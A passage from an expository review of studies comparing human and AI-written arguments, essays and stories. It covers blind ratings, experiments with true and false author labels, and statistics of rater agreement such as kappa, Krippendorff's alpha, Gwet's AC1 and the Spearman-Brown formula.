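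The study concerns the values a debate appeals to, such as safety, fairness or freedom. 120 members of university debate teams scored debates from 1 to 7 without knowing the source of each. GPT-5.4 averaged 6.01 for how clearly its debates expressed their values, compared with 5.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.77 for the human debates. The human debates scored highest, at 5.91, for staying focused on a few central values. Judges also chose the more focused of two debates on the same topic, and they picked the human debate in 74 percent of the pairs that included one.

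An automated analysis of the texts gave a similar result. Individual turns in the generated debates appealed to a wider spread of values than human turns did, even after controlling for length and vocabulary. When the topic was whether love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers mostly appealed to care for others and the welfare of all, while a system built for debating also appealed to pleasure, achievement, security, conformity and excitement. Li and colleagues caution that a wider spread of values may only reflect a more inclusive argument, so the automated measure isn't a quality score.

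The judges could probably tell which debates were human. They gave the human debates 6.42 for resembling a human debate, while the best generated ones, from GPT-5.4, got 5.09. A preference for debates that seemed human could explain some of the gap in focus. But a general bias against machines should also have lowered the generated debates' clarity scores, which were higher than those of the human debates. The human debates were originally spoken, and speech often reads less clearly than writing.

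Models in an older study also scored well without winning more often, as in Belluzzo and colleagues' debates. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) analyzed 38 debates between amateur debaters and OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. In 28 of them, the model had a set of formal rules on when to question, challenge or concede. Five professional annotators scored the transcripts and didn't learn until afterward that some of the debaters were models. They judged 51 percent of the models' arguments particularly good, compared with 31 percent of the humans'. Yet they named the human the winner in 39 percent of debates and the model in 37 percent, and called the rest draws.

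A speaker can win a debate with one reply that refutes the other side's case, but scoring each argument separately gives that reply little extra weight. De Wynter and Yuan found that in 27 percent of cases the annotators' winner was not the side with the higher total score. The annotators also agreed much less about the winner than about the individual arguments, so the winner is the noisier measure.

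### Law professors judge their colleagues

Raters who teach a subject can often spot a bad reason from their own knowledge, whereas debate judges seldom have time to check what the speakers say. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 American law schools who all taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions that students might ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40. These covered the facts of cases, explanations of rules, the policy behind rules, and hypothetical situations, such as whether someone who promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway.

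Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each and to do no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions, and NotebookLM could also use the textbook. The professors then compared pairs of unlabeled answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. Ties were not allowed, and nobody judged their own answers.

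The professors made 2,918 comparisons, including some between the two systems. When they compared a system's answer with a professor's, they chose the system's 75.33 percent of the time on average. All 16 professors preferred the systems' answers overall, and the one who favored them least chose them 56 percent of the time. The lead was similar for every type of question. The professors knew that models had written some of the answers, so any habit of marking down suspected machine text would have lowered the systems' win rate.

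Raters could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53 percent of the systems' answers and 12.06 percent of the professors'. These rates are better evidence than the win rate that the systems' answers were better in substance, because a dull but accurate answer should lose comparisons without being flagged.

Harm rates for individual professors ranged from 1 percent to nearly 40 percent. Their win rates against the systems ranged from about 3 to 51 percent, so the best professor was about level with them. Most of the others lost badly, perhaps partly because they were writing quickly. Excluding answers on topics that professors didn't teach or had to look up barely changed the results, so unfamiliar questions don't explain the losses.

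Salinas and colleagues tested whether writing style could account for the systems' lead. They measured seven features of each answer:

- length
- organization
- readability
- confidence of tone
- references to legal authorities
- signs of nuanced reasoning
- teaching devices, such as questions to the student

They then fitted a statistical model to predict a professor's choice from how the two answers differed on these features. Length was the strongest predictor. An answer longer by one standard deviation had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. Answers with more teaching devices won less often, as did those that a standard readability formula scored as easier to read.

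The systems won more often than the statistical model predicted from these features, and the difference was largest in the comparisons where the features gave them the least chance. Salinas and colleagues conclude that content probably explains part of the lead. This is reasonable, but their test relies on word counts and simple formulas. A readability formula responds to long words and sentences but doesn't measure whether an explanation is in a sensible order, so some of the unexplained lead could come from style that the features missed. Length is also partly a matter of content, because a longer answer has room for another relevant rule or exception.

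The researchers told the systems to answer in 50 to 108 words, a range taken from the professors' own sample answers, and allowed up to 155 when a question needed it. That length suits office hours but leaves little room to develop an argument or answer objections. Legal experts may also agree less about longer arguments or arguments closer in quality. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of machine-written legal arguments.

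The professors rated only two systems, both from 2025. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as an automated judge. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the professors. They had first checked that it matched the majority of the professors about as often as the best-matching professor did. This check provides limited reassurance because the professors usually preferred the machine's answer, so a judge that always chose the machine's answer would also have matched them on most pairs of human and machine answers.

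In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. An automated judge reversed the order, rating human reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. The judge's scores matched the experts' moderately well on whether a review covered the expected papers, but less well on whether the evidence supported the review's claims.

### Essays

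Early comparisons of essays used students as the human baseline. In a large study of argumentative essays in English, published in 2023 by Steffen Herbold and colleagues, teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those by non-native students, according to Park and Han. The result was notable less than a year after ChatGPT's release, but it is no longer surprising that a model can outscore students, and researchers now study why models score higher.

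The Korean study described earlier scored content and expression separately. The table shows the average scores, with the four models combined.

| Part of the score sheet | Points available | Students | Models | Models' lead as a share of the points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 40 | 20.17 | 26.21 | 15% |
| Organization | 10 | 5.44 | 9.08 | 36% |
| Expression | 50 | 27.83 | 36.50 | 17% |

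The models' lead was almost as large on content as on expression, relative to the points available. They gained 2.06 points for giving sufficient evidence, about as much as for constructing sentences well. Their largest relative lead by far was on organization. These proportions are rough because there were so few student essays.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. A language model graded the essays on seven dimensions, and the researchers weighted its grades to match the ratings of five admissions officers. After ChatGPT appeared, scores for grammar, style and clarity rose sharply, while scores for answering the question, personal voice, commitment to public service and leadership rose more modestly.

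One explanation is that a chatbot can correct an applicant's grammar but can't add to their public service experience. The researchers controlled for applicant strength, so a better pool is unlikely to account for the gains. However, the scores depend on an automated judge, which may favor machine prose. The judge's combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings, which is close but does not rule out such a preference.

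The better essays didn't help the applicants who relied on AI, which the program prohibited. In 2023 and 2024, the program was less likely to admit them than comparable applicants, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points for each AI-written essay. The estimate rose to 2.6 points when the researchers also accounted for essay quality. Admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, which probably explains part of the difference.

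Some newer essay studies have dropped the human baseline. In *ESSAYBENCH* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 14 professional annotators compared pairs of Chinese essays from seven models. Gao and colleagues observe that models now consistently score well on fluency, relevance and coherence, so these qualities no longer distinguish them. Their automated scoring method triples the weight at each level from basic to advanced qualities. Compared with equal weighting, this raised the correlation with the annotators from 0.80 to 0.82 for the best automated judge. The more demanding qualities seem to matter a little more to raters when every essay is polished.

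In a classroom study from Sweden, *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues asked 36 master's students to have a chatbot argue for a thesis, then to write a reply of at least 300 words without AI. One student admitted to using AI for the reply, which left 35 texts. Two fellow students and a teacher scored each reply from 1 to 5 on focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references. Six language models also scored the replies. The study includes no ratings of machine-written texts.

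The teacher and students gave similar average scores for logic, between 4.29 and 4.34. The teacher was stricter on content, averaging 3.80 against the students' 4.29. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the models' scores generally align with the human ones, but their measure of agreement was only 0.33 for five models and 0.17 for the sixth. One reply cited no sources, and the teacher gave it 1 for references, while Llama 4 Maverick gave it 4. ChatGPT 5.2 Instant's comment on the same reply gives word count as the basis for its content score. Scores like these can look reasonable on average without reflecting the quality of the argument.

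Adewumi and colleagues also conclude that writing counterarguments promotes critical thinking. The high logic scores only weakly support this, because the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how well the students argued beforehand.

All these studies score texts one at a time or in pairs, so they can't show whether a model's essays on the same issue repeat the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) examines this problem in published debates.

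### Presentation and substance

Models do well on presentation in most of these comparisons, but whether they also lead on substance depends largely on the human baseline. They led Korean school students on both. Experienced debaters matched Llama 3.1 on most dimensions of substance, and human literature reviews ranked above the machines'. The main exception is the law professors, who lost despite their expertise, but they were writing from memory in about three minutes. Their result is good evidence that a model can give better quick answers than most experts, but weaker evidence of how it would compare with what those experts could write in an afternoon.

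Clarity is part of effectiveness in the argument taxonomy, so better presentation should make an argument more effective without changing its cogency. The debate study only partly fits this, because Llama 3.1 was clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing, and convincingness is close to what the taxonomy means by effectiveness. Perhaps the raters cared little about presentation, or perhaps the humans made up for weaker presentation by choosing better points to attack.

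The evidence on cogency is weaker. The debate raters' scores for evidence are the closest measure of it, and the model and the humans were level on those. But a rater who doesn't know the topic can judge only whether the evidence sounds adequate. The law professors could judge the reasons themselves. They gave only one overall preference for each pair, though, so their choices combine cogency with clarity and usefulness to students.

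A common objection to blind ratings is that raters reward polished writing. Spelling and register produced much of the Korean models' lead, and length was the best predictor of which legal answer won. If raters mistake fluent prose for good reasoning, a model could win without arguing better. This matters more as models improve, because nearly all their prose is now fluent.

Clarity is part of an argument's quality. Readers can't assess a reason they can't follow, and a student with a question about contracts needs an answer they can understand. Expert raters also don't seem easily swayed by clear writing. Clarity correlated only weakly with overall quality in the 2017 study of online arguments, and the law professors were less likely to choose answers that scored as easier to read. Clear prose can even hurt a weak argument by making a missing reason easier to notice.

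Both sides are partly right. A clearer argument deserves a higher score for clarity and perhaps for effectiveness, but not for cogency if its reasons are the same. In the earlier example, frequent spelling mistakes would make the mayor's argument for closing the Harwick footbridge less clear, but they wouldn't make its reasoning worse. With or without them, the argument leaves out the cheaper repair.

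Researchers could test for this by having an editor correct the prose of human arguments without adding or removing any reasons, then showing the original and edited versions to separate groups of raters. If the edited versions scored higher for cogency, raters would be giving extra credit for the same reasoning. Researchers could also use the size of the increase to estimate how much of a fluent model's lead on cogency to discount.

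## Experiments that change the author label

Label experiments give different readers the same text under different author labels, some of them false. The editing test instead changes a text's prose and keeps its reasons the same.

### Crossing source with label

The most informative version is the two-by-two design. Researchers collect texts by people and texts by a model. They present each kind to half its readers as a person's work and to the other half as a model's, with chance deciding who gets which. Suppose 400 readers each score one story from 1 to 7, with 100 readers in each group and these invented averages:

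| Real source | Label "person" | Label "model" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Person | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| **Average** | 5.05 | 4.55 | |

The effect of source is the difference between the row averages, 5.0 − 4.6 = 0.4 in the model's favor. The effect of the label is the difference between the column averages, 5.05 − 4.55 = 0.5 in favor of the "person" label. The interaction is the difference in the label's effect between the two kinds of text. The "person" label raises ratings by 0.4 for the model's stories and 0.6 for the people's, so the interaction is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

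Interactions are harder to detect than the other two effects. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.12 for the source and label effects and 0.24 for the interaction. The first two effects are clearly above zero, but an interaction of −0.2 could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need four times as many readers to measure the interaction as precisely as the other two effects.

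If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have compared the model's 4.8 with the people's 4.9 and concluded that the stories were about equally good. With true labels, the gap between the two averages always equals the source effect minus the label effect, here 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Many other pairs of effects would give the same gap, such as a source effect of 0 and a label effect of 0.1. More readers would not help separate the two effects, because the study would still measure only the difference between them.

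Putting two different author labels on the same machine-written text isolates the label's effect, which a blind study such as Appel and colleagues' comparison of students' stories with GPT-3.5's can't measure.

Even the full design can't show whether readers reward people or penalize machines, because it has no unlabeled texts. If readers who saw no label gave the model's stories 5.1 and the people's stories 4.8, the "person" label would have raised each score by 0.1 and the "model" label would have lowered them by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively, so the effect would be mostly a penalty for machines. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), a study of persuasive writing, argues for a bonus for people instead.

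### Short stories under true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University used the two-by-two design in *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026). The final version has 1,682 adult readers, more than the draft described earlier. Each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

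Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written a story added about 3 percent. If every label had been accurate, the ChatGPT stories' lead on quality would have shrunk from 6 percent to roughly 3.

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) quotes the publisher's statement that AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings. AI stories scored higher, as did stories labeled as human-written, and these two separate effects added up.

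The evidence is stronger for the label effect than for the source effect. Both kinds of story appeared under both labels, so an unusually good story could not produce the label effect by itself. The source effect comes from comparing only three human stories with three ChatGPT stories, which is a narrow basis for a claim about AI fiction in general.

The label did not affect all readers equally. Those with positive views of AI rated AI-labeled stories higher than skeptics did. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of enthusiasts and skeptics a study recruits, and it could change as opinions of AI change.

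False labels work only if readers believe them, and two follow-up experiments with 905 adults suggest that most readers would. Each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to tell which was which. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and participants were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. If roughly half of the 905 took part in each experiment, 39 percent is too low to be chance, so those readers must have tended to mistake the ChatGPT story for the human one. People who said they knew AI well did better, so some of them might not believe a false label.

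An earlier experiment by Chu and Liu (*Journal of Communication*, 2024) also found a label effect. They used two versions of similar stories, one by ChatGPT and one by a person, and gave each an author label (Live Science, *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*). Readers rated a story poorly when they believed AI had written it, whoever the real author was (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024).

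Chu said at the time that AI wrote consistent, logical stories but was weaker than people at writing engaging ones. Sears and Weisberg's readers found the ChatGPT stories more engaging. The source effect reversed between the two studies, perhaps because the models were better or the stories were different, while the label effect kept the same direction.

Rachel Son and colleagues found a similar label effect in a 2023 survey of 260 American adults, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better*. Readers understood a human-written script and an AI-written one equally well and found them equally engaging, but they enjoyed a script more when they thought a person had written it.

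### Swapping the labels in a pair

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) applied the idea to pairwise comparison. The study used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. In the story, a man gets into an argument on a bus and later gets fashion advice from a friend. The researchers took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and asked GPT-4 to rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in the same 30 styles, such as Cockney, a sonnet or a dream.

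The 556 participants each saw five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, another saw the true labels, and a third saw the GPT-4 and Queneau labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task under all three conditions.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
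| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the people's preference for GPT-4's passages by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The swap changes both labels in a pair at once, so each figure combines one passage's gain with the other's loss. The 13.7 points and the 3 percent in Sears and Weisberg's study don't show that Queneau's readers were more biased, because a small change in how much a reader likes two nearly tied passages can reverse the choice.

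People's results under true and swapped labels average 54.7 percent, almost the same as the 55.3 percent without labels. Averaging over both labelings cancels the label effect, so the close match suggests that the unlabeled comparison fairly measured how the passages themselves compared. For the models, the average is 47 percent, against 49.4 percent without labels.

In a second experiment, 14 models each judged passages written by all 14, and the label effect was still 25.8 points, so it wasn't confined to GPT-4's writing. Haverals and Martin also found, from the models' explanations of their choices, that the same feature could count in a passage's favor under one label and against it under the other. Researchers who use automated judges should remove authors' names from the texts first.

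The human label may have inflated the measured effect on people, because it named a celebrated author and his translator while the other label named a chatbot. Some readers may have deferred to Queneau more than they would have to an unknown writer. Haverals and Martin tested other wordings on models, but those tests can't show how much Queneau's reputation affected the human participants.

### Sixteen attempts to explain a penalty

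The largest set of label experiments avoids that problem because the stated human author was usually an anonymous "participant in a prior study". *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. In 15 of them, everyone read poems or prose by ChatGPT, and only the stated author varied. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan business school where Berg works.

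Raj and colleagues then looked for something that would change the penalty.

| What they varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | Weak and inconsistent differences |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for alien characters in one experiment, but a repeat did not confirm it |
| Whether readers judged artistry or objective quality | No clear change |
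| An article for readers about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No clear change |
| A name, gender and picture for the AI | Larger in one experiment, no clear change in three later ones |
| A person using AI as a tool, or writing with its help | About as large as for AI alone |

The failed repeats are useful because a researcher who stopped after one experiment could have published the alien result, or the one about names and pictures, as a finding.

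Still, the evidence in the table is weaker than the evidence for the average penalty. The average is precise because it pools all the participants, but single experiments had between 423 and 3,590 readers, and a change in the penalty is an interaction, which usually takes more readers to detect. Some of the remedies may have a small effect that these experiments could not detect. In two experiments by Messingschlager and Appel (2022), an AI label made contemporary stories less absorbing but had no such effect on science fiction, so the kind of story may matter after all.

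One experiment showed that the AI label can lower ratings of good stories as well as mediocre ones. Raj and colleagues took five winners of a short-story competition from 2018 to 2022 and told some readers that AI had written them. The label cut the stories' appeal score by 0.39 points, and so did a label saying that a person had written them with AI. The penalty therefore also applies to human-written prose, although only this experiment used human stories and none compared human and machine stories directly. These results don't show whether ChatGPT's writing was good.

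Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to authenticity. In every experiment that measured it, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and once they controlled for authenticity, the label had no significant effect of its own. Their explanation is plausible, but they randomized only the label, not how authentic a text seemed to readers. A reader who disliked a text for some other reason might have marked it down for both authenticity and appeal. Perceived effort and emotional response also accounted for the penalty in some experiments.

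The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, when chatbots were still new to many readers. Raj and colleagues say that the penalty might persist, shrink or reverse as machine-written work becomes common. Sears and Weisberg's smaller figure of 3 percent doesn't show that the penalty has shrunk, because their stories, labels and questions differed.

### Should authorship count toward quality?

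The label effect can be read as simple bias, since two groups read the same words and one scored them lower because of something outside the text. Il Foglio calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author" famously argues that authorship should not matter when interpreting a text. The poet Dorothea Lasky, whose work was among the human poems in an experiment where readers preferred AI verse, told an interviewer "I don't care who wrote it", as Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports.

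Haverals and Martin's experiment is the best evidence for this reading. They asked which passage better matched a style, not which one people enjoyed or valued more, and the author's identity should hardly affect whether a passage sounds Cockney. Yet 14 models marked down passages with an AI label across the board, and their assessment of the same feature changed with the label. Queneau's possible claim to be the authority on his own exercises can't explain either result.

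On the other reading, authorship is part of what people value in writing, so a blind score leaves out some of that value. If the shipwreck and the survivor in a memoir turned out to be invented, most readers would think less of the book even though its sentences were just as good, and it would be odd to call them prejudiced. Publishers also act as if authorship matters. Writers have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after accusations of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

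Knowing the author can also improve a reader's judgment. Haverals and Martin cite research in which people understood satirical stories better when they knew what the author intended. The experts who disagreed about the ironic post on censorship might have agreed more if they had known whether its author was joking.

Abel and Johnson tested whether readers act on the preference for human authors. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown and told half their readers that Brown had written it. Halfway through, the readers rated the story and said how much money or work they would give to finish it. The 654 participants rated the story lower under the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more.

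The result makes it hard to treat the label effect as proof of a deep preference. But it may also reflect the situation, since people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, and a single story costs little. The experiment used only one story, so it can't show whether the same people would buy a novel labeled as AI-written.

Readers who care about human authorship often can't recognize it. One participant in the poetry experiment complained that a poem by T. S. Eliot made no sense and hadn't come from anyone with feelings. Such a mistake doesn't show that the preference is unreasonable, since a collector who can't tell a real signature from a forgery may still want the real one.

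Whether a label's effect on ratings is an error depends on the dimension being rated. Who wrote a text has no bearing on whether a story contradicts itself (consistency) or whether an argument's premises support its conclusion (local sufficiency). If a label changes these scores, the change is an error, and researchers should hide the label. Enjoyment and appreciation describe a reader's experience, which can reasonably include the thought that a person lived through something and chose these words to describe it.

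Some dimensions, such as credibility, fall between these cases. Raters can't score an argument's credibility without imagining an author, and those who see no label will often imagine a person. Blind credibility scores therefore partly reflect this imagined person and may be too high for text written by a model.

The author label on a news story is also evidence about its accuracy. ChatGPT had only keywords to work from in Baptista and colleagues' study, and a student who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the details. If a label had disclosed the keyword limit, lower accuracy scores would have been better judgments than the blind ones.

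Whether raters should see the author label also depends on the purpose of the study. An engineer comparing two models needs blind scores, because both texts would carry the same label anyway, while a publisher that discloses its use of AI needs labeled scores, because its customers will see the label. Michigan Ross notes that the US Congress is considering disclosure laws, which would make labeled scores better predict how readers will respond.

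Researchers can have the same people score a text blind, learn who wrote it and then score it again, much as Gilardi and colleagues revealed the source before asking readers whether they wanted to continue reading. The change in score estimates how much authorship matters to each rater. Some raters may repeat their first score to appear consistent, so researchers should also give a separate group the labeled text from the start.

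## How far raters agree with one another

A gap between two average scores may depend on who did the scoring. Researchers seldom hire a second panel to test this, so they check how far their existing raters agree with one another.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same score, but some of those matches are luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

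kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of texts on which the raters match. Pe is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Suppose two raters each call 50 of 100 essays "good" and 50 "poor", and they agree on 90. If their choices were unrelated, both would call 25 percent of the essays "good" (0.5 × 0.5) and another 25 percent "poor". Po is therefore 0.9, Pe is 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

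In its basic form, kappa covers two raters and counts every mismatch equally, so a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters and can allow for the size of each disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between scores for the same text. De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the set, whichever texts they belong to. For rating scales, researchers often measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores.

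| Essay | Rater A | Rater B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Here Do is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The ten scores form 45 possible pairs, whose average squared difference is 4.44, so alpha is 1 − 0.8 / 4.44 = 0.82. Kappa for the same scores is 0, because the raters match on one essay in five, which is exactly the rate expected by chance. Yet they clearly agree about which essays are good and which are bad. A reported "agreement of 0.3" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the statistic.

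### When nearly every score is high

Both statistics can be low even for careful raters when most texts get similar scores, as they did for global sufficiency in the 2017 study of arguments. In the table, two raters agree on 90 of 100 essays in each set, but in the second set they call nearly every essay good.

| | Mixed essays | Nearly all good |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "good" | 45 | 90 |
| Both say "poor" | 45 | 0 |
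| Only rater A says "good" | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B says "good" | 5 | 5 |
| Po | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pe for kappa | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Pe for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| **AC1** | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the second set, each rater says "good" 95 percent of the time. Two raters who did so independently would agree on 90.5 percent of essays, so the observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance, and alpha is −0.05.

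The statistician Kilem Gwet responded by estimating chance differently. For two categories, the chance term in his AC1 is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all ratings that are "good". This term is largest when the categories are equally common and small when one dominates. With p at 0.95 and observed agreement at 0.90, the chance term is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89. His AC2 extends the method to ordered scales and counts near misses as partial agreement.

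Both figures are correct. The raters gave the same score to most essays, which is reflected in AC1. But they never agreed that any essay was poor, so their scores can't identify the weak ones, and the near-zero kappa is the relevant figure for that purpose. The choice of statistic depends on whether a researcher wants to show that a batch of texts is acceptable or to rank the texts within it.

In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write thousands of ten-sentence narratives as material for a different experiment, so the narratives only needed to be acceptable. Raters scored a sample on six dimensions from 1 to 5. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement with AC2 because every rater gave mostly 3s or higher. AC2 was between 0.71 and 0.89 on five dimensions. On creativity, it was 0.74 for one set of narratives and 0.45 for another, each with its own two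 raters. Average scores ranged from 3.56 to 4.80. These results are decent evidence that the narratives were usable, but weak evidence that any one was better than another.

### What drives the figures

Raters agree least when they compare texts of similar quality. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) recruited 288 paid participants through the online platform Prolific. Each compared ten pairs of machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 56 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.118. Agreement would be about 56 percent if the readers of every pair split two to one, since 0.67² + 0.33² is roughly 0.56.

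Expertise did not lead to high agreement in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Two law graduates chose which of two arguments for the same side of a case was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, a kappa of 0.116. In both studies, capable models argued for the same conclusion, so the low agreement may reflect the similarity of the texts as much as the raters. The 16 law professors described earlier compared texts that differed more in quality, and all of them preferred the machine's answers overall.

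Vague instructions also lower agreement. In a separate exercise in the legal study, two research assistants counted the distinct arguments in 50 machine-written submissions and reached the same number for only one submission. One assistant had a broader idea of what counts as a single argument. A better definition might have fixed this, but more careful reading would not have.

Agreement is higher when raters can find the evidence for a score in a few neighboring sentences. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, two experienced researchers scored 300 passages in which models had filled a gap of one to three sentences. Average kappa was 0.65. It was highest, at 0.72, for how smoothly the new text joined the text on either side, and lowest, at 0.49, for narrative consistency, which requires keeping track of the timeline, characters and causes. Each rater spent an average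 of eight minutes on a passage, which probably also raised agreement.

These figures look better beside those from a more factual task. Mei and colleagues trained their own team to code research papers by answering yes-or-no questions about what each paper reported. The coders agreed 81 percent of the time, for a kappa of only 0.51.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They identify five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. The argument count looks like a case of ambiguity. Some disagreement reflects differences in taste, and rewriting the instructions won't remove it.

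They also warn that agreement doesn't prove scores are right, because raters can share a misreading. For example, raters who scored the Harwick footbridge article for coverage without the reporter's notes might all wrongly give it full marks.

### What averaging buys

Averaging over several raters cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, estimates how much:

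R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of k raters has reliability R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. R is how strongly that average would correlate with the average from another panel of the same kind and size. If r is 0.3, five raters give an R of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68.

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
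| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Three raters, the usual number, are often too few to give a reliable average. For the 1,056 stories that Chhun and colleagues used, the reliability of a three-person average ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. This implies that a single rater's reliability was about 0.11 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity, and that reaching 0.8 would take roughly 31 raters for surprise and ten for complexity. These estimates are rough. The three-person reliability for coherence, for example, was 0.29 with a margin of error of 0.28.

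A large panel can give a reliable result even when individual judgments are very noisy. In Bamberger and colleagues' study, 288 participants made about 58 choices on each of 50 pairs of arguments. The reliability of a single rater was 0.118, but the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.89 for the share of people who preferred each argument. This fits their finding that an automated judge matched the majority's choice 72 percent of the time, although two individuals agreed with each other only 56 percent of the time.

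The formula assumes that additional raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. It can't correct a bias that all the raters share. If they all favor longer arguments, averaging the ratings of a hundred of them will give a very reliable score that still favors length.

Raters can also disagree about individual texts even when their average scores are reliable. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, had three certified English teachers score 200 human-written stories and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model. The human stories averaged 3.78 for likability and the machine stories 2.59, a large gap on a five-point scale. But alpha for likability was 0.08 on the human stories and −0.21 on the machine stories. The negative value means that the teachers' scores for the same machine story differed more than scores picked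 at random from all the machine stories.

The teachers preferred the human stories as a group but hardly agreed about which stories within a group were better. Each group's average combines 600 ratings, so individual disagreements mostly cancel out. Calculating alpha separately for each group leaves out the difference between the groups, which the teachers agreed on most, so alpha for all 400 stories together would be somewhat higher. The scores are good evidence that GPT-2 wrote less enjoyable stories than people did, but they are very little help in choosing between two particular stories.

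### Crowd workers and experts

Early studies suggested that crowd workers were poor judges of machine writing. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform rate stories of up to 150 words by people and by GPT-2. When each worker saw only one kind of story, the two kinds received similar average ratings, even though GPT-2's stories were noticeably worse. English teachers could tell the difference. The workers improved when they saw a human story and a machine story for the same prompt together, because they could judge each against the other.

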